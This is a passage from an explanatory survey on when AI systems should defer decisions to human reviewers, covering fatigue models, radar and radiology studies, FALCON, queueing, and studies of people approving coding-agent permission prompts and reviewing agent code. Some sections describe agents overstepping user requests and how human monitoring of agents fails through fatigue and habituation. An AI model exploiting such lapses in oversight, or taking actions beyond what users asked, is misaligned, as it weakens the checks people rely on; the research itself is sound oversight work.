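The planner could find the peak in this example by adding cases until the total fell, because the advantage of each new case shrinks while the load cost grows, but this method can fail in other examples. Suppose the person deciding the cases is right 93% of the time with one or two cases and 85% with three or more, perhaps because two fit into a quiet half hour and a third forces her to change how she works. The total is 9.01 at two cases, dips to 9.00 at three and rises to 9.05 at four. A planner who stopped at the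 first fall would choose two cases and miss the higher total at four. Kaza and colleagues avoid this by checking every load. Hyun and colleagues had the same difficulty with their inverted-U operator, as their optimizer settled on different answers depending on where it started.

### Fewer cases done properly, or all of them in a hurry

The harm from a heavier load depends on how accuracy grows with time. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) consider an operator who has N identical tasks and a total time T, and who is right with probability f(t) after spending time t on a task. They assume that f is S-shaped, as in several psychological models of decision-making, so it stays low at first, climbs steeply around a critical time and then levels off. They prove that the best plan is to divide the time equally among m of the tasks, giving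 each T/m, and drop the rest, where m maximizes m × f(T/m).

For example, suppose an operator has 15 cases and 120 seconds, and her chance of deciding a case correctly after t seconds is f(t) = 1/(1 + exp(8 − t)). If she spends eight seconds on each case, she is right half the time and gets 7.5 correct on average. If she drops three cases and spends ten seconds on each of the other 12, she is right 88% of the time and gets 10.6 correct. Dropping five gives her 12 seconds per case and raises her accuracy to 98%, but she gets only 9.8 correct, so 12 is the best number to attempt.

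Srivastava and colleagues count a dropped task as worth nothing. If a machine handles the dropped tasks instead, each is worth the machine's chance of getting it right. If the machine is right on 70% of these cases, attempting 12 and leaving three to the machine gives about 12.7 correct decisions, while attempting ten and leaving five gives 13.3. The operator should attempt fewer cases when the machine is more accurate.

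The S shape matters here. Srivastava and colleagues show that if f is concave, so that each extra second on a case adds less than the one before, the operator should divide her time equally among all the tasks. Taking on more cases then lowers her accuracy on each one, but never reduces her total number of correct decisions. U(b) can still fall, because each case she takes on replaces a machine decision that might have been right.

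Deferring more cases to people can also mean fewer opinions on each case, as in the eye-photograph study by Raghu and colleagues. If doctors can give an average of c opinions per photograph across the whole set, and a fraction b of the photographs is deferred to them, each deferred photograph gets c/b opinions. With c = 1, deferring every photograph gives each one opinion, and deferring a third gives each deferred photograph three. If each doctor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three doctors would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

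In principle, the system should rank the photographs again for each share, as with the referral index. Raghu and colleagues simplified this by ranking them by a single doctor's predicted error, so the order stayed the same at every share. In this study, a heavier load doesn't make any doctor less accurate, so the loss from a larger share comes entirely from having fewer opinions to combine.

### The radar experiments

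Kaza and colleagues measured how people's error rates changed with load as they monitored a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects to see details such as speed, altitude and electronic signature, then classified each object as hostile or harmless by following a printed decision tree. Following the tree perfectly gives a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. The task required little of the judgement a doctor or lawyer exercises, so load could affect only how many objects people classified and how carefully they followed the tree.

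In early trials one classification took between 9 and 15 seconds, so a person could classify 8 to 13 objects in two minutes. The first experiment used two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, so the lightest load was comfortable and the heaviest was more than most people could finish. After three practice rounds, each participant did 24 rounds, six at each load in random order. They could rest between rounds to keep fatigue from affecting the results. When a round ended, the system classified any remaining objects at random, with about a 50% chance of each answer.

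Kaza and colleagues analyzed 18 of their 28 recruits, excluding the ten who completed less than 55% of the objects. The 24 rounds contained 252 objects, so a participant had to complete about 139, or just under six per round. The excluded recruits averaged fewer objects per round than the lightest rounds contained. They may have been slow or not trying. Either way, the estimated rates describe the quicker two-thirds of the recruits, and the decline would probably begin at a lower load in an unselected group.

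The second experiment tested the referral index with 15 new recruits, 14 of whom passed the same rule. The machine used a simpler decision tree with a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18%, so a careful person was better than the machine. The costs were those in the index formula above, with no cost for referral. Kaza and colleagues made 12 batches of 30 objects and used each batch once under each of two policies. The blind policy sent people seven objects chosen at random. The index policy determined which objects to send and how many, rarely more than nine. Over 12 rounds, people received 84 objects under the blind policy and between 70 and 100 under the index policy.

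The index policy gave lower total costs. A paired comparison across the 14 participants gave a t-statistic of 25.6, far larger than chance would produce. Participants didn't know the costs, so they could not have adjusted their answers to suit one policy.

This is good evidence that it matters which cases people get, but much weaker evidence about how many they should get, because both policies kept the load in a narrow range that most participants could finish. In the second experiment, people never took on 12 or 15 objects while the machine decided the rest. The peak in U(b) therefore comes from putting the first experiment's error rates into the model, and nobody observed the total value of all 30 decisions rise and then fall as the human share grew.

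### Unfinished cases or worse judgement?

Before the first experiment, Kaza and colleagues had simulated a very simple participant. This participant takes 12 seconds per object, the middle of the range from the early trials, and so finishes ten in two minutes. She follows the tree equally well at every load. With ten objects or fewer she finishes everything, and beyond ten the system decides the rest by coin flip. At a load of 15, ten objects get the tree's accuracy and five get a coin's:

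true positive rate = (10 × .87 + 5 × .50)/15 ≈ .75

false positive rate = (10 × .046 + 5 × .50)/15 ≈ .20.

In this account the person never gets worse at deciding. Her measured true positive rate falls from .87 to .75, and her false positive rate quadruples, only because the measurement includes coin flips that she didn't make.

The simulated rates came within 0.1 of the measured ones. That is respectable for a prediction with no fitted curve, but the measured rates themselves changed by only .12 and .15. An error of 0.1 is large enough that people's judgement could also have worsened. If the true positive rate at a load of 15 were .65 instead of .75, and people still finished ten objects, their rate on those ten would be about .72, well below the .87 that the tree allows.

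Kaza and colleagues used the measured rates to calculate the blind policy's load, the best fixed number of randomly chosen objects, and got seven. The simple participant would do as well on nine objects as on six, so every extra object up to nine would save the same amount and the best number would be at least nine. The measured rates must therefore have begun to worsen somewhere between six and nine. Hurrying could explain this, but so equally could differences in speed without any loss of care, since someone who takes 15 seconds per object finishes only eight. Separate error rates for finished and unfinished objects would show which explanation is right, but Kaza and colleagues report only combined rates.

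The saving from using a person can fall steeply when she is given more cases than she can finish. Suppose half the objects are hostile and a coin decides any she leaves unfinished. With the costs of the second experiment, an average decision costs 1.86 if the machine makes it, 0.96 if a person follows the tree and 5.00 if a coin decides. Compared with the machine, each randomly chosen object she finishes therefore saves 0.90, and each one she leaves to the coin loses 3.14. If she can finish ten, her total saving peaks at about 9.0 when she is given ten objects, drops to 2.7 with 12 and is gone at 13.

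The remedy is to stop answering unfinished cases at random. Kaza and colleagues chose random answers for convenience, and they note that other defaults are possible. If the machine has already examined every case, the obvious default is to let it decide the ones the person doesn't finish. In the radar example, an unfinished object then has a cost of 1.86, the same as if it had never left the machine. The saving rises to 9.0 at ten objects and stays there, instead of falling, however many more the person receives.

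If the system chooses cases by advantage, the order in which the person works on them also matters. The table shows the expected number of correct decisions under three arrangements for the earlier ten cases, when her accuracy is a constant .85 and she has time for only four.

| b | Unfinished cases decided by coin, best cases first | Returned to the machine, cases done in random order | Returned to the machine, best cases first |
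|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| 5 | 8.70 | 8.89 | 9.05 |
| 6 | 8.30 | 8.75 | 9.05 |
| 8 | 7.38 | 8.52 | 9.05 |
| 10 | 6.40 | 8.35 | 9.05 |

Returning the leftover cases to the machine removes most of the damage, but it produces a true plateau only if she starts with the cases where her advantage is largest. If she picks at random from a pile of ten, she spends her time on four average cases, and the machine gets back some of the ones it handles worst. The radar participants could click on objects in any order, so the curve might still have fallen if the system had only taken back the leftovers.

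Returning unfinished cases cannot help when the person finishes everything but does it badly. In a pilot study at a teaching hospital, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They reported on every scan, but had 16 major misses in 60 reports at double speed, compared with 6 in 60 at normal speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried, though the sample is small.

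These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a heavier load reduces accuracy on the original cases, if each major miss counts as one failed report. In the time the radiologists need to read 60 scans at normal speed, they could read 120 at double speed. They would get about 88 right instead of 54, a gain of 34. They would read about 44 of the second 60 correctly, but they would also get about ten more of the original 60 wrong. So if a machine working alone could get more than 34 (57%) of the second 60 right, it should read them, even though the hurried radiologists would get 73% of them right.

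## Fatigue that builds up over a session

A person who decides cases one after another may do well on the first and badly on the hundredth. Each case deferred to them adds fatigue, which lowers the quality of only the decisions they make later in the session. Under a time limit, by contrast, each added case leaves less time for all the others.

The ten cases from the earlier examples illustrate the difference. Suppose the person is right with probability .91 on the first case she decides, and that this probability falls by .02 with each case after that.

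| b | Accuracy on the newest case | Advantage on the newest case | Total with fatigue | Total in the timed batch | Total with fatigue, cases picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .91 | .41 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 8.34 |
| 2 | .89 | .29 | 8.95 | 8.93 | 8.40 |
| 3 | .87 | .17 | 9.12 | 9.06 | 8.45 |
| 4 | .85 | .05 | 9.17 | 9.05 | 8.47 |
| 5 | .83 | −.02 | 9.15 | 8.95 | 8.48 |
| 10 | .73 | −.26 | 8.20 | 7.30 | 8.20 |

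The timed-batch column repeats the earlier totals, where all her cases had the accuracy of the newest one. There, the added load of a fourth case lowered her accuracy on the others by enough to outweigh the advantage of giving it to her. With fatigue, the fourth case still adds .05 and doesn't affect the others because it comes last, so the best number of cases to leave to her rises from three to four. The curve also peaks when the system picks cases at random, as it did in the timed batch.

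Now suppose the extra case comes first, and let w(j) be her accuracy after j earlier cases. Her accuracy on the new case is w(0), but each of the other b cases comes one place later, which lowers her accuracy on them by a total of w(0) − w(b). The net gain is w(b), the same as if the new case had come last. So wherever the case comes, deferring it is worthwhile if w(b) is higher than the machine's accuracy on it.

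This holds only if every error is equally serious and her accuracy depends only on how many cases she has already decided. If one of four cases is far more serious than the rest, she should see it first, when her chance of error is 9%, rather than last, when it is 15%. This is harder for a live system, which must decide whether to give her each case before the next one arrives. If it gives her two routine cases first, she will be right on a difficult third case 87% of the time instead of 91%.

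If people recover when they rest, timing also matters, because the same number of deferrals can produce different totals depending on when they come. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) describes an operator's state by a number between 0 and 1 that rises while she works and falls while she idles. She performs worse when it is too high or too low, so the schedule can include a rest before each task. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) uses a simpler rule, which gives the operator a new task only when her state is below a fixed value. The paper proves that, when tasks arrive at regular intervals, no other rule can keep up with a faster stream of tasks.

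### FALCON and its simulated experts

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents FALCON, a system that learns when to defer to an expert who tires. The expert first warms up and then declines. Let ρ be the number of cases she has decided in the session, A the number at which she is at her best, and B the number at which she has lost half of what she will eventually lose. Up to A, her accuracy is

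w(ρ) = start + (peak − start) × (ρ/A)²,

and after A it is

w(ρ) = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − B)]).

The constant k sets how sharply the expert's accuracy declines around B. One of the paper's sample curves, for a session of 200 cases, has a start of .80, a peak of .95, a base of .50, a k of .09, an A of 5 and a B of 100. On this curve, she is right about 94.5% of the time after 50 cases, 89% after 80, 72.5% after 100, 56% after 120 and close to 50% at the end.

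This curve alone is enough to make overall accuracy peak when the expert decides only some of the images. FALCON's classifier was right on 65% of the images in one test set. If a system chose at random which of 200 such images to defer to this expert, overall accuracy would be highest with 108 deferred, because her accuracy drops below the classifier's after 108 decisions. About 78% of all 200 decisions would then be right, compared with 65% if the classifier decided everything and 72% if she did.

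FALCON treats deferral as a *Markov decision process*, a model of a series of choices in which each can change the situation at the next. Here the situation is the current image and the workload counter ρ, which goes up by one when the person decides the image and stays the same when the machine does. A right answer earns a reward of 1. The system learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, each with newly drawn curve parameters, so it can't rely on one expert's pattern.

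The process is *constrained* because the human share must stay between a lower and an upper limit. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share is outside these limits. For example, limits of 55% and 65% give a human share of about 60%. The lower limit makes this close to the "exactly b" version of the problem, so accuracy can fall as the human share rises.

The tests used four sets of images. Each score in the table is roughly the average percentage of correct decisions as the share left to people varies from 0 to 100%. The last column gives the best score among four rival methods, all designed for experts whose performance doesn't change.

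| Images | Classes | Cases per session | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: objects and animals | 100 | 200 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang: colon tissue | 4 | 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K: photographs sorted by emotion | 8 | 100 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone: microscope images of collagen fibers | 3 | 100 | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON generally did better than competing methods whatever share of cases went to the expert, not only on average. A further test on CIFAR-100 separated the effect of planning from that of memory. Adding a memory component to one competing method improved results when the machine kept most cases but worsened them when most went to the expert. FALCON, which also plans by learning how each deferral affects later ones, did better than both versions throughout.

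The most informative comparison changed only the fatigue curve. When the expert stayed above 80% accuracy for the whole session, no mixture of human and machine decisions beat the better of the two working alone. Mixtures beat both the machine alone and the expert alone when the expert's accuracy declined gradually from about the fortieth case, or fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. When all the methods trained on the fatigue pattern they would face, FALCON's lead over the best rival also grew with fatigue, from 0.8 points with the steady expert to 3.8 with the gradual decline and 5.0 with the rapid one.

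All the experts in these sessions are simulated. The program looks up the right answer and gives it with probability w(ρ), and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The expert is therefore as likely to fail on an easy image as on a hard one, every case tires her equally, and she never recovers before the session ends. A system that tracks workload unsurprisingly does well in a simulation where workload alone determines human accuracy.

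One test did use a fatigue curve from real people, a fall from 78% to 66% over 100 readings of breast X-rays. But the simulation applied that curve to an imaginary expert classifying colon tissue, so it shows how FALCON performs under a decline of that size, not how doctors respond to being sent fewer cases.

### Cases decided or time elapsed

In FALCON, the expert is as fresh after the machine has decided 50 cases as she was before them. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, assume instead that human accuracy depends on position in the session, so their expert is equally accurate on the fifty-first case whether she decided all of the first 50 or none of them. Sending her fewer cases early on therefore doesn't make her more accurate later, and the system should use her when she is accurate and otherwise rely on the machine.

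If making decisions causes the decline, a manager can protect the quality of human decisions by leaving fewer of them to people. But if time at the desk causes it, only breaks or shorter sessions will help.

Mou and colleagues also looked at how often real people's accuracy falls during a session. In an existing collection of image labels, 2,571 online workers had each classified 200 small pictures into ten categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Only 18 lost more than ten percentage points between their first 100 pictures and their second 100, and nine of those had passed the attention checks. FALCON's simulated experts on CIFAR-100, also over 200 images, have a base accuracy of 40% to 50%. The real task was easy, and many workers may have declined by less than ten points, but drops as large as the simulated ones were rare.

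The workers who did decline followed different patterns. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy between pictures 100 and 120 and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. A curve with one warm-up and one permanent decline fits the first worker reasonably well but does not fit the second at all.

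When Mou and colleagues replayed these three workers' actual answers, a system that accounted for time was more accurate than one that ignored it, by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But all three workers had labeled every picture before the system existed, so the replay can't show whether they would have stayed accurate with fewer pictures to label.

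### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Turan applies the idea of cumulative fatigue to coding agents. A guard, a program that combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer a larger share of the actions. The test set has 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult ones. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous if they go through unchecked.

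The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the forty-fifth, and reaches the minimum of 20% at the sixty-fifth. The table shows the human share that lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

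| Capacity C | Best human share | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak in safety results from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says. Without fatigue, this reviewer would catch everything, and the best policy would be to defer all 125 actions.

The curve falls because reviewers tire and because the guard defers the riskiest actions first. As the guard defers more, the last actions it adds are mostly harmless, so reviewing them catches little but tires the reviewer for the dangerous actions still to come. Fatigue alone would not make the curve fall. Even the most tired reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions they see, while nobody catches an action that the guard allows. If the guard deferred actions at random and they arrived in random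 order, each extra review would therefore add to the expected number of dangerous actions caught.

The best share can therefore be far above the reviewer's capacity. A share of 64% means 80 reviews, eight times the capacity in the first row. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls to its minimum of 20% long before the last review, but many of the deferred actions are dangerous, and a 20% chance is better than none.

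The order of the actions also affects the results. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the simulated reviewer would, by the formula, let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them under full deferral at the three capacities. Turan's figures are higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late in the list, when the reviewer was more tired.

The labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the majority label matched his 74% of the time. He also notes that assuming a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is too optimistic, so the true amount of danger let through would be higher whatever share of decisions people handle.

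### Permission prompts in long sessions

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

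Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the pattern fatigue would produce.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the coding agent and published the figures in the announcement that made the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured. In an earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, accepted that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but pointed out that the classifier still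 let 11% of the commands through.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Only sessions with many prompts could contribute to the second figure, and those sessions may have belonged to testers who clicked through prompts quickly from the start, or to tasks with more routine commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. The comparison would be fairer if it did, and if every session ran beyond 50 prompts.

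Even if fatigue caused the whole fall in the catch rate, it would explain little of the poor performance, because the testers were already missing 83% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session. Had they kept up their early catch rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which would remove only 36 of their 910 misses, or 4%.

Part of the problem may be that prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.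 Those users had stopped reviewing altogether, so a fatigue curve wouldn't describe them.

Better information can improve approval decisions without reducing reviewers' workload. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared ways of presenting an agent's request and found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from simply showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Organizing that evidence into a statement of the likely consequence was associated with a further reduction of uncertain size.

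Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise the same 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. It blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the second group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the rules had allowed 15 automatically. The two arrangements differed in more than the number of prompts, so this doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless. But if fatigue from prompts were the main problem, the second group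 should have blocked more of the overreach.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. If they were too tired to judge anything, they would presumably accept the plans too. The difference fits better with the explanation that users have learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

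This learned inattention is called *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Within one session it can look like tiredness, since both grow with the number of prompts. But sleep should cure tiredness, while habituation can carry over to the next day and the next month. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. In interviews, 18 practitioners gave familiarity as the main reason for taking less care, and some also mentioned the number of requests. Nearly half of those surveyed (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, but people may overestimate how careful they are.

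In Anthropic's test, the best share of decisions to leave to people doesn't depend on whether they were tired or habituated, because the classifier caught far more of these commands than people did at every stage of the session, including the first prompt. If real users do no better, handing even one such prompt to them instead of the classifier lowers safety. Blocking every command that either people or the classifier blocked would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

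### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period of seven months. It analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had checked at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. In each reviewer's first tenth of reviews, reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes, compared with 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they asked for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

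A simpler comparison of each reviewer's early and late periods showed approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is consistent with the result by tenths, where approval averages 29.3% over the first five tenths and 36.7% over the last five. The larger rise comes from comparing only the first and last tenths. Over the session, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

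Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell by 28%. The median time from submitting a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in the queue, so reviewers could have read each change more quickly but started later.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals:

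- **Easier changes.** The median size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so later ones were not simply shorter.
- **The passing of time.** A statistical model with both experience and calendar date linked approval to experience and hardly at all to the date. The two increase together for any one reviewer, however, which makes them hard to separate.
- **General leniency.** In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose.
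- **Improvement in one agent.** Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving by similar amounts for three of them, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. A fourth went the other way, but with very little data.

The comparison with human-written code is strong evidence against ordinary tiredness. A tired reviewer should become less careful with everybody's code, but the rise appeared only for code written by agents. The seven-month period is also evidence against tiredness, because reviewers could recover each night. The study therefore does not measure fatigue within a session.

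Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have justifiably come to trust the agents after seeing them do good work. A growing backlog may have led to longer waits and eventually to approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated and approved changes with less inspection. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. They argue that if the trust were justified, reviewers would approve more changes but inspect them just as thoroughly.

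That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Three agents showed similar shifts, so an improvement in just one of them is an unlikely explanation, but all three could have improved. The evidence for a backlog is also weak, since longer waits were only slightly linked to approval, and that link could easily be due to chance.

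Time spent reading would be better evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two warning signs: review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and review time that doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Neither sign is conclusive alone, because an experienced reviewer may also read faster without missing more. Adding known faults to some changes and counting how many of those faults reviewers find would measure the quality of human review directly.

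The three interpretations call for different changes to the human share. If the agents have improved, people have less to add and can safely review fewer changes. If reviewers have a backlog, more staff or fewer changes per person should help. If reviewers are habituated, a smaller load may not be enough, because a person can get used to harmless changes at ten a day as well as at thirty. Yu and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between kinds of work and having a second person check after a long run of approvals.

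## Queues, delay and fixed staffing

Even a reviewer who never tires, hurries or loses interest can receive too many cases. Her decisions stay equally good, but the cases wait longer, and a correct decision that comes late may be worth less than a slightly worse one made immediately. For example, if a card payment is under review for an hour, the customer has probably left the shop.

### One reviewer, 20 cases an hour

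Suppose 100 cases an hour reach a system, which defers each one to a single reviewer with probability b. She takes three minutes per case on average, so she can handle 20 an hour. Two standard assumptions make the waiting time easy to calculate. Cases arrive at random, independently of one another (a Poisson process), and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The average time from deferral to decision, including the review itself, is then

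60/(20 − 100b) minutes.

We can turn this into a utility curve by assuming that the human advantage is 0.4 on every case and that each hour a case spends waiting or under review lowers utility half as much as a wrong decision does.

| Human share b | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system | Hourly gain from better decisions | Hourly cost of delay | Net gain over full automation |
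|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 12 minutes | 3 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 18% | 30 minutes | 9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 19% | 60 minutes | 19 | 7.6 | 9.5 | −1.9 |
| 20% | grows without limit | grows without limit | 8.0 | grows without limit | falls without limit |

The gain from better decisions rises linearly with the share of cases sent to the reviewer, because the reviewer is equally good on every case. The net gain is largest at 15%, and at 19% the system would do better with no reviewer.

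The queue forms because arrivals and review times are irregular. If cases came at even intervals and every review took exactly three minutes, no case would wait at any share up to 20%. With random arrivals, the reviewer sometimes has nothing to do, and she can't save that idle time for the next burst. Irregular review times cause half the waiting here. If arrivals stayed random but every review took exactly three minutes, the average time at 19% would be 31.5 minutes instead of 60.

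The averages describe a queue that has been running for a long time. At 19%, the backlog takes days of continuous work to build up, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would do better than the table's averages. Above 20%, the backlog builds up sooner. At 25%, five more cases arrive each hour than she can decide, so about 40 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

An extra deferral does most of its harm by delaying other cases. When 15% of cases are deferred, one more an hour spends 12 minutes in the system and adds a total of 36 minutes to the others' times. Its own delay takes away 0.1 and the delay to the others 0.3, which together cancel the 0.4 gained from a better decision. This resembles the load cost under a time limit, except that the other cases lose time instead of accuracy. A planner who counted only each case's own delay would keep deferring until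 that delay cancelled the 0.4 gain, at 48 minutes and a share of 18.75%. The reviewer would then add nothing, because every deferred case would lose as much from delay as it gained from the better decision.

Adding a second, equally fast reviewer who takes cases from the same queue would cut the average time at 19% from 60 minutes to just under four.

### The price of a place in the queue

A fixed human share does not change with the length of the queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) work out how a system should adjust as the queue grows and shrinks. They make the same two assumptions about arrivals and review times, but allow several reviewers to share the queue.

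At any moment, the state of their system consists of the backlog, q, and θ, which measures how unreliable the machine currently is. θ changes at random, as it might when fraudsters switch to a new method. Each case arrives with a risk score, s, between 0 and 1. If the machine decides the case, the expected loss from error is c(s, θ), which rises with both s and θ. Escalating the case to the reviewers incurs a fixed fee and lengthens the queue.

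Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected future cost from a given state, with later costs discounted. One more case in the queue raises this cost by

V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

Wang and Rachev call this difference the *shadow price of capacity*. Nobody pays it as a bill, but it measures the harm that one more case does by delaying others, now and later. The system should escalate whenever

c(s, θ) ≥ fee + shadow price.

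Because the left side rises with s, the rule is to escalate every case with a risk score above a threshold and let the machine decide the rest.

The escalation threshold rises with the backlog because each extra case does more harm in a long queue than in a short one. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, an automated decision on a case with score s costs 50s² when the machine is reliable and 100s² when it isn't, and the fee for escalating is 2. A reliable machine should therefore escalate cases with scores above 0.20 when the shadow price is zero, but only those above 0.40 when a backlog raises the shadow price to 6.

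When the machine becomes unreliable, two effects move the threshold in opposite directions. The machine's errors do more harm, which lowers the threshold. If the shadow price stayed at 6, the threshold would drop from 0.40 to 0.28. But more cases will also warrant escalation in the near future, which makes places in the queue more valuable and raises the shadow price. If it rose from 6 to 14, the threshold would return to 0.40.

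Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if, at every risk score, the cost of automation rises at least as much as the shadow price does at any backlog. This condition is very strict. In the simulation, automating a case with a score of zero has no cost whether or not the machine is reliable, so the condition can hold only if the shadow price never rises. The threshold fell in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will in practice.

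No threshold can make up for too few reviewers. If an organization sets a maximum risk score above which the machine may not decide, people have a minimum workload, which is larger when the machine is unreliable. In the earlier example, suppose this safety rule requires people to decide 15 cases an hour when the machine is reliable and 30 when it isn't. If the machine is unreliable a fifth of the time, the average is 18 an hour. The reviewer can handle 20, so the queue grows when the machine is unreliable and shrinks when it is reliable. If the machine is unreliable two-fifths of the time, the average is 21. The organization must then break its safety rule or let the queue grow forever, unless it hires more people or turns cases away. Even a queue that doesn't grow forever may be very long, and the safety rule doesn't account for how long people wait for a decision.

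The simulation is poor evidence of how much a moving threshold lowers costs. Its average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with a threshold that followed only the backlog, and 26.1 with one that also followed reliability. But the fixed-threshold policy kept an average of only 0.22 cases with the reviewers, so the machine was deciding nearly everything. If the reported costs are per minute, as they appear to be, the stated arrival rate, review times and costs imply that a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23, which is less than the supposedly optimal policy.

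### Reviews that also teach the machine

On a social network, a classifier keeps or removes each post at once, and a reviewer may later reverse its decision. There are too many posts for people to review each one first. Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this work. In its model, a delay in review matters only while the classifier's decision is wrong and people would still be looking at the post.

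Let r be the expected loss per period from leaving the classifier's decision on a post in place, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people view it. The expected loss is rℓ if nobody reviews the post, and rd, up to a maximum of rℓ, if someone reviews it after d periods.

In one example, a post arrives every period and stays live for 100 periods, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period. The classifier alone loses 100r per post. If the system defers every post to the reviewer, the queue grows by an average of one post every two periods. After 100 periods, about 50 posts are waiting and each takes two periods on average to review, so a new post waits for its entire lifetime. From then on, deferring every post is no better than reviewing none, even though every human decision is correct. If reviews involved no waiting, the reviewer could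 handle half the posts and the average loss would be 50r.

Lykouris and Weng propose a simple rule called BACID. It sends a post to review if at most βrℓ posts of the same type are already waiting, where β = 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime). With one type and a lifetime of 100, β is 0.1, so the rule accepts a new post if at most ten are waiting when r is 1, or at most five when r is 0.5.

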